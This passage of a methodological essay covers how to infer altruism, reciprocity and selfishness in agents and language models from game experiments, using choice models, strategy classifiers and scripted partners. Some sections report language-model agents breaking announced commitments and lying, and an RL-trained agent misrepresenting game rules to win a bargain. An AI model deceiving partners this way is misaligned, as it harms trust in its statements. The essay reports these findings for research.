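The model can also misclassify a habit as altruism. Suppose an agent answers "cooperate" in 90 per cent of rounds, regardless of payoffs or partners. If the experimenter restricts α to values between 0 and 1, the best fit is an α of 1 with a λ of about 0.63. The fitted model predicts 92 per cent cooperation with defectors and 87 per cent with cooperators, and it would take roughly 200 rounds with each type of partner to show that the agent's rates don't differ in this way. Adding a constant to the log-odds allows for such a habit, but the experimenter must then estimate three unknowns, which takes at least three suitable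 decisions.

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu had GPT-4o play the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games, each with six sets of payoffs, and fitted a richer choice model than the one described here. GPT-4o's parameter for "guilt", the dislike of having more than the other player, was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. But its choices barely responded to the payoffs, and its beliefs about what the other player would do had little connection with its own moves. The high guilt parameter may therefore reflect a habit of cooperating rather than a concern about unequal payoffs.

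### How much of a gift is noise

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) separated altruism from noise in this way in *Private costs and public benefits*. Each of 32 students played ten public goods games without learning the results in between. In each game, a student had 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each if kept. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the student, for a net cost of 3 or 1 cents, and gave between 2 and 12 cents to each other member of a group of two or four. The benefit to others varied independently of the cost to the student.

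A selfish student who makes mistakes would contribute more when contributing is cheaper, but wouldn't respond to what the others receive. The students responded to both the cost and what the others received, and more strongly to the cost. In the simplest fitted model, a student would give up at most 10 cents to give the others a dollar. This corresponds to an α of about 0.09, and the estimated λ is about 0.06 for payoffs in cents.

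According to this fit, the students were less altruistic than their raw contributions suggest. In one game, contributing a token cost a student 1 cent and gave 2 cents to each of three other people. The students contributed 10.7 of their 25 tokens on average. At the fitted weight, the 6 cents for the others are worth only 0.6 cents to the student, which is less than the cost. Under the model, keeping the token is therefore the better option, and most of the giving is noise. The model predicts an average contribution of 11.3 tokens. With the same λ and no altruism, it would predict 9.4, and a uniform random chooser would contribute 12.5.

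Students varied widely around these averages. When Goeree and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each student, the amount a student would pay to give others a dollar ranged from about 45 cents to minus 50 cents, though only one negative estimate was statistically significant. The estimates exclude three students who never contributed. In the most favourable game, contributing cost 1 cent and brought the others 18 cents in total, so we know only that their α was below about 0.05.

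The students might also have enjoyed contributing for its own sake, which economists call warm glow. An agent with only this motive would ignore how much the others receive. A model with warm glow instead of altruism fitted the students' choices worse. *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1993) measured how contributions respond to the trade-off between the public and the private good by giving each participant a new trade-off after every decision. According to Goeree and colleagues, however, the same two researchers later found a significant warm-glow effect but no evidence of altruism.

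The altruism weight also doesn't account for how many people share the benefit. When contributing cost 3 cents, students contributed 7.7 tokens if one person received 6 cents, but only 4.9 if three people received 2 cents each. A formula that adds up the others' payoffs predicts the same contribution in both games. An α estimated in groups of one size may therefore not apply to groups of another size.

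### Sorting agents by the nearest type

Instead of estimating α, an experimenter can compare an agent with a list of reference agents and pick the closest. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, did this with 176 students, who each made eight or eleven decisions in dictator games. The value of a gift varied. In one decision, for example, the student had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points if kept and 1 point if given away, and in another these values were reversed. Three types covered 43 per cent of the students exactly, and Andreoni and Miller assigned the rest to the type whose choices were closest:

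| Type | Exact matches | Share after assigning everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 40 students | 47.2% |
| Payoff equaliser | 25 students | 30.4% |
| Total-payoff maximiser | 11 students | 22.4% |

An exact match is strong evidence, because an agent choosing at random would almost never produce one. The nearest type is weaker evidence, because every agent has one. If we measure distance by the squared difference in tokens given, about four in five agents that choose uniformly at random would count as payoff equalisers, because an equaliser's gifts are nearer the middle of the range than those of the other two types. An agent that gave away everything in every decision would also count as an equaliser, because the list doesn't include a pure altruist.

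Andreoni and Miller used the consistency test described earlier to guard against random choosers. In simulations, 78.1 per cent of random choosers failed the test with eight decisions and 94.7 per cent failed with eleven. Only 18 of the 176 students failed, three of them by a serious margin. Experimenters who sort learned agents by type should run this test first, so that they don't assign a type to erratic agents.

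For the students who matched no type exactly, Andreoni and Miller fitted a formula with two parameters. One is the weight on the student's own payoff, much like 1 − α. The other is how readily the student trades one person's payoff for the other's, so the formula also covers the payoff equaliser, which α alone leaves out. In an additional test, 34 students could lower both players' payoffs by the same proportion. Eight did, mostly when the other player would have received far more, and neither this formula nor any other objective that values more points for both players can explain that choice.

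### Recognising strategies in repeated games

In repeated games, the types on the list are strategies such as tit-for-tat, and the usual method is strategy frequency estimation, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. It assumes that each player follows one strategy on the list but departs from it in a share *e* of rounds. If a player's moves match a strategy in *m* of *n* rounds, the probability of that record under the strategy is

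(1 − *e*)^*m* × *e*^(*n* − *m*).

The method finds the value of *e* and the share of players following each strategy that together make the full set of records most probable. The error rate plays a similar role to λ, except that it makes mistakes equally likely whether they lose the player a little payoff or a lot. An estimate of *e* close to one half suggests that no strategy on the list describes the players.

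Huynh and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a player's strategy from its moves. They used simulated players that always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat, or played win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Some simulations included random errors in 5 per cent of moves, and the best classifier was right about 94 per cent of the time on records with these errors. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only the cases in which it gave one strategy a probability above 90 per cent. The most common label was win-stay-lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 per cent) and GPT-4o (34.1 per cent), and unconditional cooperation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7 per cent).

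A record can pass the 90 per cent threshold even if none of the four strategies fits it well, because a classifier of this kind only compares the strategies with one another. Suppose a record matches tit-for-tat in seven of ten rounds and each of the other three strategies in five. With an error rate fixed at 5 per cent, each extra match multiplies the odds by 19, so an ideal classifier gives tit-for-tat a probability of 99 per cent. But a tit-for-tat player with that error rate would match in 9.5 rounds on average. If the error rate is 30 per cent, which fits this record better, the probability falls to 64 per cent.

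If two players choose every move by coin toss for ten rounds, an ideal classifier with a 5 per cent error rate will still give one of the four strategies a probability above 90 per cent in about two-thirds of cases. The trained classifier may behave differently on such records, and the simplest way to find out would be to test it on some.

Short games also make strategies hard to distinguish. If both players cooperate in all ten rounds, the record fits unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well. Huynh and colleagues recognised this and used additional rules to assign every label that fitted. But a model that always cooperated with a copy of itself would then appear to divide its play evenly between the three strategies. The published shares therefore partly reflect how often the partner defected, because only a defection separates these strategies. They also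 describe the same numbers in the game as payoffs in some places and as penalties in others. Under the wrong reading, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors would swap labels.

### When the rewards are unknown

So far, the experimenter has known what each outcome is worth to each player. In a larger environment, an agent may also have preferences that nobody has written down. Suppose an agent keeps bringing ingredients to the pot. It may find cooking rewarding, or it may be helping a partner who does. If it stops when paired with a partner who gains nothing from cooking, the second explanation becomes more likely.

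Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a general method. It belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. They assume that each agent maximises its own reward plus an altruism level times the average reward of the others in its group. A level of 0 is selfish, and a negative level means that the agent gains from harming others. With one partner, a level of 1 corresponds to an α of ½. (They write λ for this level and β for choice precision.)

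They prove that a single group generally leaves the rewards ambiguous, even if the altruism levels are known. But if each agent appears in two groups, and the groups behave differently enough, its altruism level can be determined exactly and its rewards up to a constant. This takes only one more agent than the group size, because three overlapping groups can then include everyone at least twice.

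The proof has to assume that the choice precision is known, because doubling an agent's rewards and halving its precision would not change its behaviour. In games with stated payoffs, the points fix the scale of the rewards. The proof also assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, that they have reached an equilibrium, and that each is equally altruistic towards everyone, which is not true of a reciprocator.

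Villin and Dimitrakakis tested several methods on simulated agents in randomly generated three-player games. They scaled the error in the estimated altruism levels so that random guessing scores 1. With the same total amount of data, their best method's error fell from 0.352 when it observed one group to 0.024 when it observed four different groups. A second method, which assumes that the agents follow a logit-like rule, improved much less, from 0.059 to 0.040. The simulated agents did follow such a rule, which gave this method an advantage it might not have with real language models.

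Such errors matter when someone uses the estimates to build an agent. In a simulated kitchen, Villin and Dimitrakakis observed slightly antisocial cooks, inferred their rewards and built an AI partner with a chosen level of altruism. With their best method, the AI partner helped the remaining cook almost as much as one built from the true rewards. With an earlier method that used a single group, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the cook and sometimes made things worse.

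### Matching language models to rule-based agents

An experimenter can also run many rule-based agents and find the ones whose results most resemble those of a language model. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a game of up to 40 turns in which 20 agents build industry and military forces, attack their neighbours and use up a shared environment. The language-model agents all ran on GPT-5 mini. The rule-based agents had fixed preferences for what to produce and three further settings that controlled when and whom they attacked. All the rule-based agents in a run had the same randomly drawn settings.

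For each version of the language model's prompt, Bhandary and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of rule-based runs that best matched the language model's runs in resource levels over time and rate of attacks. The selected runs clustered around particular values of aggressiveness, risk aversion and opportunism. The evidence doesn't support reading these values as the language model's own dispositions. Bhandary and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters of the two kinds of agent cannot be matched directly, because the language model acts on a prompt and the rule-based agents act on numerical preferences. They also found that the rule-based runs reproduced the overall trends but not the effects of changing the prompt.

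When the language models could announce their next attacks, the share of runs in which the environment collapsed fell from 40 to 7 per cent. The agents failed to follow 44 per cent of their announcements, and 65 per cent when the prompt explicitly allowed lying. The rule-based agents make no announcements, so none of their settings corresponds to this behaviour. The prompts also falsely told the language models that they could regenerate the environment. A language model might therefore use up resources because it expects them to return, whereas a rule-based agent does so only because of its preferences.

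Selecting the closest 1 per cent of rule-based runs also guarantees a match, even if it is a poor one. A useful comparison would be the distance between two runs of the language model with the same prompt. If the closest rule-based runs are much further than that from the language model's run, their settings don't describe even the language model's overall results.

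## Scripted agents as partners

In a repeated game, an agent's record depends partly on its partner. The experimenter knows how a scripted partner plays. If the partner is instead another language model or a copy of the learned agent, the record reflects two unknown dispositions.

The figures that Affonso reports for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much this matters. The model cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. Consider a simple agent that has these two rates and always cooperates in the first round. Its average rate of cooperation would be:

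| Partner | Rounds | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 10 | 94% |
| Copy of the agent | 10 | 76% |
| Copy of the agent | 100 | 44% |
| Coin-tosser | 10 | 54% |
| Always defects | 10 | 14% |

The agent follows the same rule throughout, but its cooperation with a copy declines because each occasionally defects without provocation and the other rarely forgives. Self-play also can't distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, because neither ever defects first.

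Comparisons between models have the same problem if the models met different partners. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play one another as well as scripts, while nine frontier models played only scripts. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate of 1.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's 71.5 per cent were therefore measured against different partners. The partners can't explain this gap, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.1 per cent of rounds even after its partner had cooperated. But Affonso also reports a gap of 30 percentage points between Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models and its frontier models, and suggests that more capable models cooperate more. Some of that gap may come from the partners, because the Haiku models played several models that almost always defected and the frontier models did not.

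For this reason, *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) warns readers not to compare scores between its experiments. One of its games was Chicken, in which each player can dare or give way. Daring scores highest if the other player gives way, but both players score badly if both dare. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96 per cent of rounds and scored 69.6 out of 100 on average, while the 3B and 30B versions never dared and scored 87.5 and 87.3. If all its opponents had given way, the 8B model would have scored higher than the other two.

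### A battery of partners

An experimenter can avoid these problems by giving every learned agent the same set of scripted partners. An unconditional cooperator shows whether the agent takes advantage of a partner that never retaliates. An unconditional defector shows how long the agent tolerates being exploited. Tit-for-tat shows whether the agent can keep cooperation going when cooperating is in its interest.

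A random partner cooperates at a fixed rate, so the agent gains nothing by cooperating with it. Testing several rates shows how the agent responds to more and less hostile partners. Including a partner that defects in the first round and then always cooperates shows whether the agent forgives.

These are the expected rates of cooperation in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, if the payoff maximiser knows its partner's rule and the length of the game:

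| Agent | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tit-for-tat | Random, 20% | Random, 80% | Defects once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pure altruist | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reciprocator (tit-for-tat) | 100% | 10% | 100% | 28% | 82% | 90% |
| Reciprocator (grim) | 100% | 10% | 100% | 12.5% | 45% | 10% |
| Random chooser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

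No single partner is enough to identify an agent. The maximiser and the altruist behave almost identically with tit-for-tat, and the altruist and both reciprocators behave identically with the unconditional cooperator. The two reciprocators also behave identically with each of the first three partners, although one forgives after a round and the other never does. The total-payoff maximiser would have the same row as the pure altruist, so separating those two takes another game, such as the dictator game.

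A learned agent that doesn't know its partner's rule may cooperate with an unconditional cooperator out of caution rather than goodwill. The experimenter can tell the agent the rule, but this also reveals that the partner is a program.

### One selfish agent in three games

The expected profile also changes with the game. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained four agents with objectives ranging from mildly competitive (−15°) to strongly altruistic (75°). They then trained another agent purely for its own reward, with these four as partners, and tested it with unfamiliar partners from Melting Pot, including unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat players and grim players.

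The games took place in small virtual worlds where players collected resources that determined their moves. In this table, each pair gives the agent's points for cooperating and then for defecting:

| Game | With a cooperator | With a defector | What the selfish agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 or 2 | 0 or 2 | Cooperate mainly with cooperators |
| Chicken | 3 or 5 | 2 or 0 | Cooperate mainly with defectors |
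| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | Defect with everyone |

The agent had the same objective in all three games, but an observer who saw only the Stag Hunt might call it a reciprocator. In Chicken, it seemed to reward defection.

The selfish agent's result in the Prisoner's Dilemma also depended on its training partners. All four had learned to cooperate or defect unconditionally, so the agent had nothing to gain from cooperating. It kept defecting when tested with tit-for-tat and grim partners, which would have rewarded cooperation. It scored 0.74 on average on Melting Pot's scale, while exploiters trained with the test partners scored 1.00. Its constant defection therefore reflected its training partners as much as its objective.

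### A random opponent as a measuring instrument

*Modelling agent's preferences by its designer's social value orientation* (Zuckerman, Cheng and Nau, 2018) used a random opponent to measure the social value orientation of programs. The programs could not answer questionnaires because they could only play games with two players and two actions. They played the "life game", which has new random payoffs between 0 and 9 in every round.

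They adapted the ring measure, a questionnaire on which people choose between pairs of allocations. In one item, option A gives the respondent 26 points and another person 97, and option B gives them 38 and 92. This becomes a game if both players choose an option and each receives the "self" points from their own choice plus the "other" points from their partner's:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
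|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 123, 123 | 118, 135 |
| **Agent chooses B** | 135, 118 | 130, 130 |

Whatever the other player does, switching from A to B gives the agent 12 more points and the other player 5 fewer. So the agent faces the same trade-off as in the questionnaire and doesn't need to guess the other player's move.

The agent first plays *n* rounds of the life game with the tester, and then one of the ring games, rescaled to the same range of payoffs. After repeating this for the different ring games, the experimenter adds up the points that its choices gave to itself and to the other player:

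angle = arctan(sum of points to the other / sum of points to itself).

Zuckerman and colleagues call this angle the agent's para-SVO, because it depends on the tester. An agent that normally seeks equal payoffs may start to favour its own payoff after playing with a selfish partner, which moves its measured angle from 45° towards 0°. A random opponent has no orientation for the agent to adapt to. The researchers checked the procedure with reference agents. An agent that maximised its own worst-case payoff had an angle of 0°, one that minimised the other player's best-case payoff had −90°, and a prosocial agent had 45°.

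They then measured 28 programs written by students and compared the angles with the students' own questionnaire results. The correlation was 0.4 in the first round and rose to about 0.55 over the next few rounds before declining. It was about 0.6 for the 12 programs that ignored the game's history. For the 16 that adapted, it varied between −0.4 and 0.4, which is within the range that chance would produce with so few programs.

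A random opponent can mislead an agent that adapts. Zuckerman and colleagues give the example of a prosocial agent that starts to protect itself after its opponent happens to make a run of aggressive moves. Averaging over many runs reduces this error, but it doesn't show whether an agent reciprocates. An agent that copies its partner will cooperate with a coin-tosser about half the time, just as another coin-tosser would.

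They therefore replaced the random opponent with a series of testers, each with a fixed orientation between −90° and 90°. A tester at angle *x* maximises cos *x* times its own expected payoff plus sin *x* times the other player's. They call the resulting list of angles, one for each tester, a behavioural signature. Among 71 student programs, the average angle rose as the testers became more prosocial. About 45 had the same angle with every tester, so the rise came from the remaining third.

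### Language models with random partners

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. This probability ranged from 0 to 1, and each model played 100 games of 100 rounds at each setting. The models were told to get as many points as possible in the long run, which against these partners meant defecting in every round.

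All three models instead cooperated more when their partners did. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with partners that cooperated up to 40 per cent of the time, and its cooperation rate rose steeply when the partner's rate was between 60 and 70 per cent. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with hostile partners and never reached 100 per cent, even with partners that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time unless its partner always cooperated, when it almost always did too.

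Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3 as exploitative, but it cooperated with the one partner it could have exploited in every round. A grim player, which cooperates until its partner first defects and then always defects, would show much the same pattern. With a partner that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, it would cooperate in only about 10 of 100 rounds on average. Grim was also the strategy that best matched Llama 3's moves. The experiment can't show whether the model was unwilling to exploit a cooperative partner or never discovered that it could.

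The length of the game history in the prompt had a large effect on how Llama 2 played against a constant defector. When it saw the complete history, it settled on defection after five to ten rounds, but then began to cooperate again and always cooperated after round 50. When it saw only the last ten rounds, it continued to defect. An experimenter might easily have read the first result as extreme tolerance of exploitation. Fontana and colleagues chose the ten-round history because it produced the defection they considered logical, so Llama 2's firmness with hostile partners partly reflects that choice.

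Ten rounds may therefore be too few to show how a model treats a partner once it has worked out the partner's rule. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* ran a tournament between language models and classical scripts, with 20 repetitions of each pairing, and found that the models' lead grew as the games got longer.

### Newer models

Affonso's battery had 13 scripts for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results for newer models range from strong reciprocity to almost complete indifference to the partner's moves:

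| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso calls Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 "strict reciprocators" and Gemini 3 Pro a "grudge-holder" because Gemini rarely forgives. But GPT-4.1 cooperated after a defection even less often than Gemini did. A low rate of cooperation right after a defection doesn't prove that an agent bears a grudge, since tit-for-tat always defects right after its partner does. The test for a grudge is how the agent behaves once its partner has returned to cooperating.

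*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and then cooperated. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, GPT-4 responded to the single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, as the grim trigger strategy does. Games against an unconditional cooperator or tit-for-tat would not have revealed this behaviour unless GPT-4 itself had defected.

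Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after defection than after cooperation, which Affonso says matches no known heuristic. A selfish agent that makes mistakes would behave similarly, because it gives up less payoff by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. If the agent expects its partner's last move to be repeated, the logit model with an altruism weight of 0 and a choice precision of 1 gives cooperation rates of 12 per cent after cooperation and 27 per cent after defection. This is only a possible explanation, because the published rates combine ten different games, but it requires no preference for being exploited.

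The models also differ in the last round of a ten-round game. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped from above 54 per cent in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, though he allows that it may just not apply backward induction. A tit-for-tat player would also cooperate in the last round if its partner had cooperated in the ninth. A payoff maximiser paired with a tit-for-tat partner would defect in the last round, as Gemini did, but if it knew its partners' strategies, it would never cooperate with unconditional or random ones. The published averages pool all partners, but Affonso has released the full dataset, so other researchers could separate Gemini's games by partner to check whether it followed this pattern.

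*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) paired nine models with partners that always cooperated or always defected. The models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a two-player public goods game, in neutral wording and in stories that made defection unethical, for example by casting it as misreporting earnings to a business partner. The researchers measured reciprocity by how closely each move matched the partner's previous one.

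An agent that ignores its partner scores 50 per cent on this measure, because it matches the cooperator exactly as often as it fails to match the defector. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never cooperated in the neutral version, so it scored 50.0 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.4 per cent, about halfway between ignoring its partner and copying it perfectly. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.2 per cent, slightly lower than an agent that ignores its partner.

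Backmann and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of the experiment helped to predict cooperation. The behaviour of the partner, which followed one of two scripts, accounted for 36.9 per cent of the total for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It accounted for only 9.0 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, and that estimate was not reliably different from zero, so Llama may not have responded to its partner's behaviour at all.

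### When the agent recognises the script

Nobody benefits from the points a scripted partner earns, so Houser and Kurzban could use computer partners to measure confusion separately from kindness. If a learned agent works out that its partner is a program, it may defect only because it sees no reason to be kind to a program. Its record against scripts would then look the same as that of an agent that exploits everyone.

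*Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) cites work by Kiesler and colleagues showing that people behave differently when they know they are playing against a machine.

Language models can identify a scripted partner's rule from its moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with five fixed strategies. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers estimated how strongly it believed that its partner always cooperated and how likely it was to defect. In one example, from round 14 of a game with a partner that always cooperated, the estimated probability of defection rose sharply once the model had correctly identified the partner's strategy.

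A payoff maximiser would do the same if it discovered that its partner never retaliates. The example doesn't show whether the model saw the partner as a program or as a trusting player, which we would need to know to predict how the model would treat a trusting person.

An experimenter can test whether an agent exploits scripts only because their points count for nobody by adapting the dictator-game control in which the points disappear. The partner makes the same moves in two versions of the game, but one prompt describes it as playing for another user, who keeps its points, and the other describes it as a program whose points count for nobody. If the agent defects only against the program, its exploitation of scripts is poor evidence about how it treats others. If the agent defects equally in both versions, either it disregards the other user's interests or it doesn't believe the description.

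Adding occasional errors makes a script harder to recognise, but it also changes the test. A grim player cooperates in all 100 rounds with a partner that always cooperates, but in only about 20 with a partner that cooperates 95 per cent of the time, although its willingness to exploit others is the same.

### Partners that respond and adapt

Unconditional and random partners can't punish, and tit-for-tat can punish only by defecting. None of these scripts can threaten, make an offer or refuse to play, so researchers can't use them to test whether an agent bargains fairly or gives in to pressure. A script that ignores messages also can't be deceived.

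*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) shows what such a battery would miss. In one of its games, two agents exchange messages and then propose how to divide ten coins. Each holds a hand from rock-paper-scissors, and the coins are worth more to the agent with the winning hand. An agent trained by reinforcement learning misrepresented which hand beats which, claimed to have the winning hand, and proposed a division on that basis. GPT-5 Nano, which was not being trained, accepted. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent trained by a different method learned to play tit-for-tat.

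Adaptive partners can also find weaknesses that fixed ones never exploit. Zuckerman and colleagues entered three simple agents with fixed rules in tournaments with the 28 student programs. The simple agents' average payoffs fell as the games got longer, because some of the student programs learned to predict and exploit them.

Still, responses to fixed partners can predict play with adaptive ones. Zuckerman and colleagues used the behavioural signatures to predict the average payoff for every pairing of the 71 student programs over 100 rounds. Predictions from the programs' initial angles alone had a typical error of about 0.5 points, compared with an average payoff of about 5.5. Adding up to about 20 rounds of their responses to the fixed testers improved the predictions. Most of the programs didn't change their angle in response to the testers, which made prediction easier.

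There is less evidence for language models. Backmann and colleagues also had some of the models play one another in one of their stories, about companies choosing between clean and polluting production. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B rarely cooperated with the scripts or other models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were relatively cooperative with both. Llama's behaviour was more erratic in the public goods game.

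Checking this more thoroughly would take many repetitions. In single-round games between ten smaller models, Mammadli and colleagues detected more differences between the models as they added repetitions, up to about 150. Affonso had frontier models play each script once per game.

An experimenter could use the battery to predict how often two models will cooperate with each other. An agent with the two response rates reported for Claude Opus 4.6 should cooperate with a copy of itself in about 76 per cent of rounds, on average, over a ten-round game. If the real model cooperated in nearly all of them, its responses to scripted agents would be a poor guide to how it treats other models.

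## Language models prompted to play a disposition

Researchers can script a pure altruist for the Prisoner's Dilemma in one line of code. But in a negotiation held in ordinary English, nobody can work out in advance which sentence would give the altruist's partner the highest expected payoff, because that depends on how the partner would react to each of the countless things the altruist could write. The same difficulty arises when agents use software tools or edit shared documents. In these settings, researchers therefore replace the script with a language model told to act as a selfish, altruistic or neutral agent.

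The experimenter knows what instruction a prompted agent received but not what rule it follows. The model may ignore an instruction to be selfish, understand "selfish" differently from the experimenter, or lack the skill to carry out the instruction. The experimenter can't tell whether any of these has happened from a label such as "rational agent", the name of the baseline in the Concordia contest.

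A prompted reference agent has an advantage over a script because it can run on the same model as the learned agent. If that model tends to pick the first option or misreads a tool's description, the error affects both agents' scores, so a difference between the scores is more likely to come from the instruction.

### Five characters in two games

In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) had three versions of GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in five roles: altruistic, cooperative, selfish, competitive and a control. The prompts described characters, such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader. The altruistic and cooperative roles generally cooperated and gave the most, followed by the control, then the selfish and competitive roles. The evidence convincingly supported only three of the study's ten hypotheses,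 including the prediction that the altruistic and cooperative roles would cooperate more than the selfish and competitive ones.

The altruistic role did not clearly exceed the cooperative one, and the selfish role did not clearly exceed the competitive one. The choice of games may explain this, because even perfect role-players would tie in some of them. A pure altruist and an agent maximising the total payoff both always cooperate in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agent maximising its own payoff and a competitor both keep everything in the dictator game.

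Another finding counts against using the altruistic role as a pure altruist. In the repeated game, models playing the altruistic and cooperative roles responded to their opponent's behaviour, whereas a pure altruist cooperates whatever its partner does. The selfish role also needs to be checked against a payoff maximiser, which cooperates with tit-for-tat until the last round. A "selfish" role-player that keeps defecting against tit-for-tat loses points, so it is imitating a popular idea of selfishness rather than maximising its payoff.

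An instruction can also state an objective instead of describing a character. Phelps and Russell describe an earlier experiment in which John Horton told GPT models to care only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff, or only about their own payoff. In one choice, the agent could take 600 units and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave 700. A payoff maximiser takes the 600. A total-payoff maximiser takes the 500, because the total rises from 900 to 1,200. A payoff equaliser also takes the 500, because the gap falls from 300 to 200. The instructions had the expected effects only in newer versions of GPT. Unlike a description of a ruthless equities trader, objectives like these determine the correct choice, so an experimenter can count the role-player's mistakes.

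### Setting a level and recovering it

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether a prompt can set the strength of a tendency as well as its direction. They used seven prompts for each of four tendencies, ranging from −3 to +3. For risk aversion, +1 meant a "mild preference for certainty and avoiding risk" and +3 meant an absolute one. They then estimated each model's level only from its answers to about 350 multiple-choice questions, not from the prompt.

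Their estimates rely on a model in which success requires neither too much nor too little of a trait. Suppose an agent has to choose the most fuel-efficient of three cars: a red one that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. A strong preference for red leads it to pick the red car, and a strong preference for blue leads it to pick the blue one. The agent succeeds if its preference lies within a band, here from −2 (towards blue) to +2 (towards red). For a preference θ and a band from *l* to *u*, the probability of a correct answer is

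σ(*s*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*s*(*u* − θ)) / σ(*sr*)²,

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), *r* is half the width of the band and *s* sets how steeply success falls at the edges. The first factor is small if the agent has too little of the trait and the second if it has too much. The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. With the basic slope set to 1, *s* is 1.65 for the car question, which gives these probabilities:

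| Preference for red (+) or blue (−) | 0 | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the yellow car | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

This question can't distinguish a preference for red from an equally strong preference for blue, so the test also needs questions with off-centre bands. The estimate is the θ that makes the whole set of right and wrong answers most probable.

The third answer option helps separate biased agents from random ones. It lowers a random chooser's success rate from half, which is roughly the rate of an agent at the edge of a band, to a third. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues designed the option so that strongly biased agents would never choose it. In the car question it is the yellow car, which neither colour preference favours. In a question about research funding, the options are a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 and a 75.2 per cent chance of $515. Neither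 a cautious agent nor a reckless one has any reason to take the $400, so an agent that often does is probably confused.

The recovered levels usually rose with the instructed ones, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. But the levels themselves can differ even when the correlation is high. For the tendency to answer beyond its knowledge, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.97 over all seven prompts, but its recovered levels were −1.77 and +1.34 when the instructed levels were −3 and +3. Llama 3.2's recovered level for the same tendency stayed below zero even when the instructed level was above zero.

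Introversion was the hardest of the four to set. Only four of the twelve models reached a correlation of 0.9, which is a bad sign for role-players in social settings. NVIDIA's Nemotron did worst, with 0.12. Its recovered level was +2.74, close to extreme extraversion, when it was prompted for extreme introversion. The estimation method may be partly responsible, because an agent that gets every question wrong could be far above every band or far below it. GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt didn't fit any level, like those of an agent choosing at random.

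The unprompted models were not always neutral either. Llama 3.2's default risk-aversion level was −2.79, close to the reckless end of the scale. An experimenter who wants a neutral reference agent therefore has to test for neutrality and can't just leave out the role.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also checked whether the bands are useful for questions they had not designed. They trained a classifier to use 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands to predict whether a model would answer questions from six existing benchmarks correctly. Adding the bands raised the classifier's score on benchmarks not used in training by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain for new questions from benchmarks used in training was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

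### A battery that includes altruism

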